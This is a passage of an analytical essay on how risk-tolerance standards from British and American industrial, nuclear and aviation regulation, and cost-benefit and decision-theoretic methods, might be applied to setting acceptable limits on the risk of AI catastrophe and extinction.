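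The approach sorts risks into three bands, according to one person's yearly chance of dying from the hazard. A risk above 1 in 10,000 to a member of the public is unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable", and the regulator usually asks for nothing more. A risk between the two may be tolerated, but only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. The public's limit is ten times stricter because somebody else imposes the risk on them.

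HSE chose one in a million because it is tiny beside the risks of ordinary life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 100. The upper limits rarely constrain an industry, since in most industries the risks are far lower. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers were killed at work. HSE also acts on risks far below the limits when the public is upset enough. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centers, although such deaths had been rare.

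HSE considered relying on cost-benefit analysis alone and rejected the idea, partly because such analysis sets no upper limit on risk. HSE believes society finds some dangers unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". That seems to cover human extinction, though HSE was writing about workplaces and did not mention extinction.

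### American reactors and aircraft

In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of sudden death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to the risk of dying from cancer. At American death rates of the time, these goals came to about 1 in 2 million per year for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 per year for cancer.

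Both goals limit the risk to the average neighbor but not the total number of deaths. A plant beside a city could meet them as well as a plant in a desert, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. The goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, but they influenced later rules. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects numerical limits from many industries, lists a separate American target for core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would meet that target, but the worldwide record of between 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 4,800 would not.

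The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour is even easier to misread. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies it to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a failure or combination of failures that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. British regulators derived the figure for the Concorde in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which left one in 10 million per hour for all such faults combined. Checking that total for every new design was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

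The figure is therefore not a passenger's chance of dying, and the FAA says it is not a target for accident rates either. At the accident rate the British regulators started from, someone who flew 50 hours a year would have had a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of being in a severe accident.

Besides calculating the probability of a catastrophe, a manufacturer must show the FAA, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause one. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. AI developers could adopt a rule against single points of failure even for dangers they can't quantify, because the rule doesn't depend on a probability estimate.

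### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk treats 100 deaths in 100 separate accidents the same as 100 deaths in one explosion. Many people mind the explosion more, so regulators also draw a line on a graph that plots the yearly chance of an accident killing at least N people against N. An activity is intolerable if any part of its curve lies above the line.

HSE gives one point on such a line. It considers the risk from a single industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is higher than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where thousands of people lived near oil and gas installations. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it barely tolerable after the operators had made improvements.

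Regulators can extend the line to larger accidents in different ways. The simplest is in proportion, so that ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely:

maximum yearly chance = 0.01 / N

At 50 deaths, this gives 1 in 5,000, and at 500 it gives 1 in 50,000. The product of deaths and probability stays at one hundredth of a death per year. A stricter line divides by N squared, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The Netherlands long used a line of that kind for chemical plants. It reflects a special aversion to large disasters, since one accident that kills 500 people counts as worse than ten that kill 50 each.

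### The British criterion applied to AI

An AI catastrophe, as the forecasters define it, would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. That is 16 million times the 50 deaths in the British criterion, so extending the criterion proportionally gives a limit of 1 in 80 billion per year. The LEAP experts' estimate of 0.3 percent by 2030 is about 1 in 1,500 per year, roughly 50 million times that limit.

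This comparison is flawed because HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crowded stadium. HSE does refer readers to methods for extending the criterion to other numbers of deaths, but it almost certainly did not intend them to be used for a factor of 16 million.

The extended limit is also lower than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is 800 times as often as the limit would allow. No one could ever show that an AI system met the limit, so it would amount to a ban if regulators demanded proof. As Ord and colleagues' formula implies, the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would far exceed 1 in 80 billion.

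Another problem is that the criterion covers one site, while the forecast covers the whole AI industry. Suppose the world had 100,000 sites like those on Canvey Island and AI were allowed as much risk as all of them together. The limit would then be 1 in 800,000 per year, and the experts' estimate would still be about 500 times that limit.

Another approach starts from the limits on individual risk. In a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying, so a 1 in 1,500 chance of catastrophe means a 1 in 15,000 chance of death for each person. That is slightly below Britain's upper limit for the public. The American approach gives a limit of one in a million per year, which is 0.1 percent of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put that risk at 9 percent by 2100, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per year.

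| Existing standard | Highest yearly chance of an AI catastrophe it would allow | LEAP estimate (1 in 1,500) compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British upper limit for one person | 1 in 1,000 | within the limit |
| British "broadly acceptable" level for one person | 1 in 100,000 | about 70 times too high |
| British 50-death criterion, shared by 100,000 sites | 1 in 800,000 | about 500 times too high |
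| American nuclear goal, applied to all global catastrophes | 1 in 1 million | about 700 times too high |
| British 50-death criterion, one site | 1 in 80 billion | about 50 million times too high |

AI passes only the first test, and not by a safe margin. That result assumes a catastrophe kills 10 percent of humanity, the minimum in the LEAP definition. If the typical catastrophe killed half, each person's risk would be 1 in 3,000, well over the limit. HSE also says that a low risk to each individual can add up to an unacceptable total, and the expected total here is 530,000 deaths a year, nearly half as many as die on the world's roads. Passing the first test would put AI in the middle band, where its developers would still have to take every reasonably practicable precaution.

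The strictest figure in the table is not a sensible limit for AI. Even without it, a risk of the size the experts estimate would be unacceptable under any standard that counts the deaths together, unless the benefits of AI justify an exception. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* similarly objects that many people accept probabilities of extinction far above what regulators allow for the death of one person.

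HSE's advice on new housing suggests that regulators should be stricter while a danger can still be avoided cheaply. It advises against building homes near a chemical plant if the risk to a typical resident would exceed 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the limit for people who already live beside a hazard. HSE reasons that refusing permission costs little compared with rebuilding a plant. Like the proposed homes, the most dangerous AI systems haven't been built yet, but the companies that want to build them would dispute that stopping is cheap.

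### Proposals for AI limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, distinguishes three kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a probability of a given harm, a capability threshold is something a model can do, and a compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Regulators can measure computation early and easily, but it is a poor guide to danger. The European Union's AI Act uses it as a first filter and places extra duties on developers of models trained on more than 10^25 operations. Capabilities are a better guide, and testers can measure them. A risk threshold refers to the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

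Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody uses a model to release a deadly virus, and analysts think 50 people a year would try. The model reaches the limit if it raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 500,000. Researchers look for a test score that corresponds to that much help, and that score becomes the capability threshold. If the company adds safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten, it can release a model that would help ten times as much without them.

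The weak step is converting a test score into a 1 in 500,000 increase, which depends on the same kind of expert judgment as the ransomware models. The advantage is that the company has to explain why the threshold is where it is. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit fixed in advance discourages a company from deciding that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They also warn that a company facing a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates, as the space shuttle's managers did. Their main reservation is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

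An Oxford meeting of experts from government, industry and universities came closer to setting numerical limits. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, describe its proposal to sort AI systems into tiers by the probability and severity of harm, and to require safeguards for each tier. In their illustration, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. They think this would work best for cyberattacks, because small attacks happen before large ones and victims already report many of them. For loss of control, the danger most likely to end in extinction, they consider the range of outcomes too wide to quantify with current tools, and they would base the tiers on written scenarios instead.

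Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations in 2025 for setting thresholds of intolerable risk. They argued for setting good thresholds now rather than waiting for perfect ones. Ziosi and colleagues note that the proposals extend to deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm, which tests of a model's capabilities may not reveal.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who corrected the collider argument, wants developers to calculate the probability of losing control before they build a superintelligent system. In 2025 he and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. During the Second World War, some physicists on the atomic bomb project feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton said he would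 have stopped the project if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million.

If Buck's account is accurate, Compton set a numerical limit on the risk of human extinction, which hardly anyone has done since. But Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later said the physicists had never calculated such a probability and had shown ignition to be impossible. They could show this because they understood how a fireball loses heat. There is no comparable theory of how an AI system might escape control, so a company that followed Tegmark's advice today would mostly be reporting an opinion. His advice would still be useful if it led a company to admit that it could not do the calculation.

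### What companies and governments have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The commitment let them define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. Governments at the summit said they intended to identify thresholds too.

Nearly all the companies that followed through defined their thresholds by capabilities. OpenAI, for example, set a threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches it if progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Such a threshold is measurable, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster becomes once a model crosses it. Bengio and colleagues also found that the companies' policies differ in how often they require tests, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether they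 call for deleting a dangerous model or only pausing its development.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. None of the twelve expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. Some described half of it:

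| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | Acceptable probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | not stated |
| xAI | more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | not stated |
| Meta | a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | not stated |
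| Google DeepMind | "severe harm", undefined | not stated |

xAI set no tolerance for loss of control, and Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set one for models that pursue goals of their own. No company gave a measurable standard for the safeguards on a released model, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed. Only four of the twelve made even a moderately clear promise to stop development if their safeguards fell short.

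These scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, not how carefully they behave. Three of the assessors had also helped write the framework behind the criteria. Neither limitation affects the finding that no policy stated a probability, which anyone can check by reading the documents. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that AI companies still mostly used capabilities in place of risk. A company could object that a number would be false precision. Stelling and colleagues answer that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot tell what that level is or notice when it rises.

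The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone, objects to the policies as a whole. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the policies fall short of what mature industries expect, even though those industries face smaller disasters and don't have to assess systems that can undermine the assessment.

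The new laws mostly require companies to set their own limits. Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign must sort each major risk into measurable tiers and say which tiers are acceptable and why. They must also leave a margin for error and may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. The tiers have to refer to capabilities, but estimates of probability are optional.

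California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million, but that it is unclear what would count as one because so much of the language is vague. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. That threshold is close to HSE's 50 deaths, but HSE also sets a maximum tolerable frequency for such events.

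New York came closest to setting a legal limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage, but it left courts to decide how much risk was unreasonable. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

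### How marginal risk lets the total climb

Many companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety policies are most useful where a model adds risk beyond that of existing tools. This approach makes sense because if anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a server, withholding a second one protects almost nobody. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same approach to models that anyone can download, and treats the added risk as minimal when similar capabilities are already cheap and accessible.

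A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines in use, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and its competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently state which baseline they use, and warns against comparing new models with the most dangerous AI already available.

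Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and regulators allow any model that raises the current chance by no more than 10 percent. If each new model raises it by the full 10 percent, they all pass, and after 25 models the chance has risen almost elevenfold, to about 1 in 900. If the regulators had compared every model with the original 1 in 10,000, they would have rejected the second one.

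Comparing risks with competitors' can also lower everyone's standards. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in Anthropic's policy under which the company might reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's policy had a similar clause. GovAI points out that one careless company could lead many others to relax their safeguards at the same time. Even if only one company does so, the added risk may not be small, because some harms grow with the number of users. If two models sometimes give dangerous medical advice and each has its own customers, the second adds to the harm however bad the first is.

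European railways avoid this by using a relative standard. Ziosi and colleagues describe the French principle GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. A new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays the same or falls. But a new AI model often adds to the models already available, and its maker can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it.

*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, argues that marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to the total, cannot excuse much. It reasons that there are only three to ten leading developers, so one developer's share should be at least about a tenth of the total. A commenter disputed this with an example of three developers who are each 80 percent likely to cause a disaster independently. The total risk would be 99.2 percent with all three and 96 percent without one of them, so that developer adds only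 3.2 points, about a thirty-first of the total. But the share is this small only because disaster is nearly certain already. If each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total is just under 3 percent and each contributes about a third of it, as the post says.

A regulator could avoid the problem by setting a limit for the whole industry and dividing it among developers, much as the Concorde's regulators divided their limit of one in 10 million. If the industry limit were one in a million per year and there were ten developers, each would get one in 10 million. Because the total is fixed, each newcomer would shrink everyone's share, and the developers would object to that. Caputo and colleagues note that debate has focused on how each company manages its own risk, although society bears the risk from all of them together.

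### Who may set the limit

At present, AI companies decide how much risk to tolerate. They know their own systems best, and a regulator who set a numerical limit now might choose badly. But the companies also profit from releasing models. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that any of the twelve companies they studied had asked outsiders how much risk it should accept.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting the limit, and the British record supports them. Engineers estimated the risk at Canvey Island, but ministers decided whether it was tolerable, after a debate in a parliament that the residents had helped elect. Experts can help estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is very uncertain, but an AI researcher has no special authority to decide what chance of death other people should accept.

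Caputo and colleagues suggest involving the public more directly, through surveys or studies of the risks people already accept in daily life. The Forecasting Research Institute found that survey answers about tiny probabilities depend heavily on the wording. Studies of everyday risks are limited because someone who accepts the risk of driving has chosen it and benefits from the trip. A government also cannot require everyone's consent, because a single refusal would stop any dangerous activity. HSE's upper limit substitutes for consent by guaranteeing each person a minimum of protection, however much others would benefit.

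No national regulator can offer that guarantee for a catastrophe that crosses borders. The residents of Canvey Island could vote against the ministers who judged their risk tolerable. The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, but nearly four in five people live elsewhere. If the American or Chinese government decided that a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe was worth taking, people in Brazil or Nigeria would face the same danger with a smaller share of the benefits and no vote. Their governments could protect them only by persuading the two countries to accept a common limit.

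## Can cost-benefit analysis weigh human extinction?

Britain's safety regulator declined to rely on cost-benefit analysis alone because the method sets no upper limit on risk. But a government with only a limit still doesn't know how much to spend on getting below it, or whether a technology's benefits could justify exceeding it. Cost-benefit analysis addresses both questions by converting harms, precautions and benefits into dollars, which means putting a price on lives when the danger could kill everyone.

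### The price of a small risk

Economists value the prevention of deaths by measuring what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying, rather than certain death, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They either ask people or observe how much more employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

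Suppose AI exposes each of 340 million Americans to a 1 percent risk of death, and the government can cut that risk to zero. Doing so would save an expected 3.4 million lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

| Risk of death removed | Expected American lives saved | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 34 million | $340 trillion |
| 1% | 3.4 million | $34 trillion |
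| 0.1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.01% | 34,000 | $340 billion |

Few policies would remove the risk of extinction entirely, but even a small reduction is worth a great deal. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians should work on AI safety if they can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, because that would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

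The method starts to fail in the top row of the table, which implies that each American would pay $1 million to remove a 10 percent risk. Most Americans don't have $1 million. And someone who accepts $1,000 to run a 1 in 10,000 risk would not accept $10 million to die for certain. The value of a statistical life is a price for small risks, so it is most reliable in the lower rows.

Even there, the price comes from people considering their own deaths in a world that continues without them. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects their children to live on if the job kills them. If people would pay extra to keep their families and societies alive, the table understates what preventing extinction is worth to them.

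### Posner's lower price for remote dangers

Richard Posner, an American judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), he valued a life at $50,000 and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At that value per life, the total is equivalent to 12 billion lives, about twice the number of people alive at the time.

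Posner chose such a low value because the disasters he had in mind, such as a particle accelerator destroying the planet, were extremely improbable. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of how courts might handle such a danger, objects that a life is not worth less because the chance of losing it is small. It substitutes $5 million per life, or $30 quadrillion for 6 billion people, which is 50 times Posner's total. It then adds future lives at $129,000 per person per year. At that rate, one year of life for 6 billion people would be worth $774 trillion, which is more than Posner's total for human extinction.

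The objection is right about tiny risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk should, to be consistent, pay about $1 to remove a 1 in 10 million risk. At Posner's value, they would pay half a cent. Many people ignore risks that small, as did the drivers who said they would skip their seat belts, but this is a mistake, and a government has less excuse for making it.

### A $400 billion test

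Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no weight to future generations. They propose US programs against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these programs would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

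With a world population of up to 9 billion, each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that American agencies normally use, leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the values they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

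Shulman and Thornley's assumption that the programs would reduce risk by 0.1 points is a judgment, and it is the weak part of their argument. On the cautious assumptions, the programs break even at about 0.06 points, so they would fail the test if the true reduction were 0.05 points. AI also accounts for no more than $10 billion of the cost, so the result is mostly about pandemics.

Shulman and Thornley leave future people out of their cost-benefit analysis for political reasons. If the loss of every future generation counts in full, almost any sacrifice now is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in risk. A government that accepted this could end up cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization, and voters would throw it out.

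Analysts usually keep future lives from dominating the total by discounting them. At 3 percent a year, a death a century from now counts about a nineteenth as much as a death today, and all future years together count as much as about 33 years at full weight. At 0.1 percent, they count as much as 1,000 years. Agencies justify discounting on the grounds that money can earn a return elsewhere and that people are impatient, but neither reason shows that a later death matters less to the person who dies. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who expect humanity to die out also have a reason to consume now instead of saving, so a higher risk of extinction makes them more impatient and less willing to pay to prevent it.

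### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of the people exposed to it, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

His main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. The calculation counts only the interests of people already alive.

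Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and exactly zero in the other third. Spending nothing is best when, approximately,

years of spending × share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove × value of the removable risk < 1

where the value is a fraction of one year's GDP. In the main example, this product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product falls to 0.3 and even the first dollar is wasted. The same happens if the money is five times less effective. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety research removes, so Jones drew that number from almost the whole range between 0 and 100 percent. The two-thirds therefore partly reflects the ranges he chose.

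### How much risk AI's benefits could justify

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked whether to use AI at all if it brings great wealth but might kill everyone. He supposed that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The largest risk worth taking depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth would improve it by only a limited amount.

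With γ at 2, Jones's assumptions make the future worth 325 years of today's consumption per person without AI and about 342 with it. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − risk) × 342 is more than 325, which means a risk below about 4.9 percent. Other assumptions give very different limits:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
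| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than wealth. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. Jones finds the first row unappealing because it would justify almost any gamble for enough money. He also concedes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would consider extinction worse.

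Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They assume that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and set γ at 1.5, yet they find that society should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent, about a seventeenth of Jones's 4.9 percent. Two careful models of the same choice can therefore give limits that differ by more than a factor of ten, even without any disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

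### The dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. Martin Weitzman (2008) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that it may be infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 trillion, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss ten times less likely. Each possible loss adds $100 billion to the expected loss. If losses have no upper bound, the expected loss is infinite, so an analyst can't compare it with the cost of a precaution. Statisticians say such a distribution has a fat tail because the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly as they get worse.

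Weitzman argued that fat tails are normal for unprecedented dangers. Analysts have only limited experience from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and their uncertainty about that spread makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. He guessed that under gradual climate policies, there was a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of global warming within about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called such estimates "wildly-uncertain" but argued that nobody could do much better.

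William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail is not enough. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption falling to a very low level c is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite if

k + 2 > γ

The loss is finite when k is 1.5 and γ is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and γ is 3.5. The infinite result also requires that zero consumption be infinitely bad. Nordhaus showed that, under this assumption, people would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000, a 1 followed by a million zeros. No society behaves like that, so he preferred to treat total ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

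Nordhaus added that an infinite expected loss does not by itself justify any policy, because the worst outcomes might be ones that no policy can prevent. He suggested testing whether extreme events should determine a decision by including rarer and rarer ones. A city could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing, the planners can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, there is no best policy. Nordhaus found no proof that climate change is a case of the second kind.

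Weitzman also made the loss finite, by giving the end of civilization a price much like the value of a statistical life. An AI catastrophe has a natural bound, since it can't kill more than the 8 billion people alive. But the choice of bound can still change the result greatly, depending on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. In the example above, stopping at $10 quadrillion leaves five possible losses and an expected loss of $500 billion. Raising the bound a millionfold, to include future generations, only increases the expected loss to $1.1 trillion. But if each tenfold larger loss is five times less likely, rather than ten times, the same change raises the expected loss from $3.1 trillion to $205 trillion.

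Very large bounds also let tiny probabilities dominate every decision. If the future could hold a quadrillion lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save a million of them in expectation. Supporters of almost any project could claim that it lowers the risk by that much, and opponents could claim that it raises the risk by the same amount. Nobody could check either claim, and the chance of an error in the reasoning is far higher than one in a billion. This is a good reason to ignore such arguments, but it doesn't apply to the usual case for AI safety, which relies on experts' estimates of the risk that are often 5 percent or more.

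### The cost of delay

Precautions against AI could also cost lives, if they delay medical advances that AI would have made possible. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend that to 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

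(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

or if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The first calculation would equally favor a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years to live. Bostrom himself notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. That reluctance also counts against the high limits in Jones's last column.

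Waiting for safer AI is usually a better option than never building it. Bostrom's basic formula for the best launch date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(death rate now − death rate after launch) / (death rate now + rate of safety progress)

If safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, this gives about 19 percent. The best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and about nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

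But this formula exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. At that lower rate, the risk at launch should be about 6 percent instead of 19, and the best delay when starting from a 20 percent risk grows from eight months to roughly a decade. Counting future generations would lengthen it further, since a delay would harm them far less than extinction would. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count.

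In his more detailed models, Bostrom favors moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years, when researchers can test the real system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the total risk if it begins within about the first 13 months and raises it after that. The results differ because Bostrom mostly assumes that an advanced system is harmless until launch, whereas in the paper's model a more capable system is more dangerous to keep during a pause.

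### Decisions that are easy and decisions that are not

An analyst can often avoid estimating the risk by calculating how much a precaution must reduce it to be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it lowered each American's risk of death by 1 in 340,000. That is one part in 3,400 of the total risk if the total is 1 percent, and about one part in 34 if it is 0.01 percent. Halving the value placed on a life would only double the required reduction. Cheap precautions are therefore worthwhile across a wide range of assumptions, unless they do nothing or make AI more dangerous, for instance by speeding up its development.

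Whether cost-benefit analysis supports building superintelligent AI at all depends on the inputs. A 5 percent risk of extinction is far above Growiec and Prettner's limit and just above Jones's limit with γ at 2, so both would rule it out. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones's model favors going ahead. The result therefore also depends on how much a second century of life is worth, which better evidence about the danger would not settle.

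A one-year delay is harder to judge. If AI would halve the world's death rate as soon as it arrived, about 31 million more people would die because of the delay. If every death counts equally, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. That is impossible if the risk starts at only 0.1 percent, but if it starts at 10 percent, the delay needs to remove just a twenty-fifth of it.

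## How can one decide when no probability can be trusted?

Whether a one-year delay in AI development is worthwhile depends on whether the risk of extinction is closer to 0.1 or 10 percent, and informed people hold both views. Under deep uncertainty, a government may have no good reason to adopt either figure, but it still has to allow the development or stop it. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without a single probability. Philosophers have used some of these rules to define more precisely the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing protection against serious harm.

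### Three rules applied to one choice

Suppose a government can let companies build a powerful new AI system or hold it back. Letting them build it is worth 100 if the system proves safe and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, while holding it back is worth 20 either way. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of letting them build it is 100 − 1,100p, which is more than 20 only if p is below about 7.3 percent.

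If experts' estimates run from 0.1 to 25 percent, the expected value of going ahead could be anything from 98.9 to −175. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the range. Neither option passes that test here, so the government needs another rule.

| | AI proves safe | AI proves catastrophic | Worst outcome | Lowest expected value | Largest regret |
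| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −175 | 1,020 |
| Hold back | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

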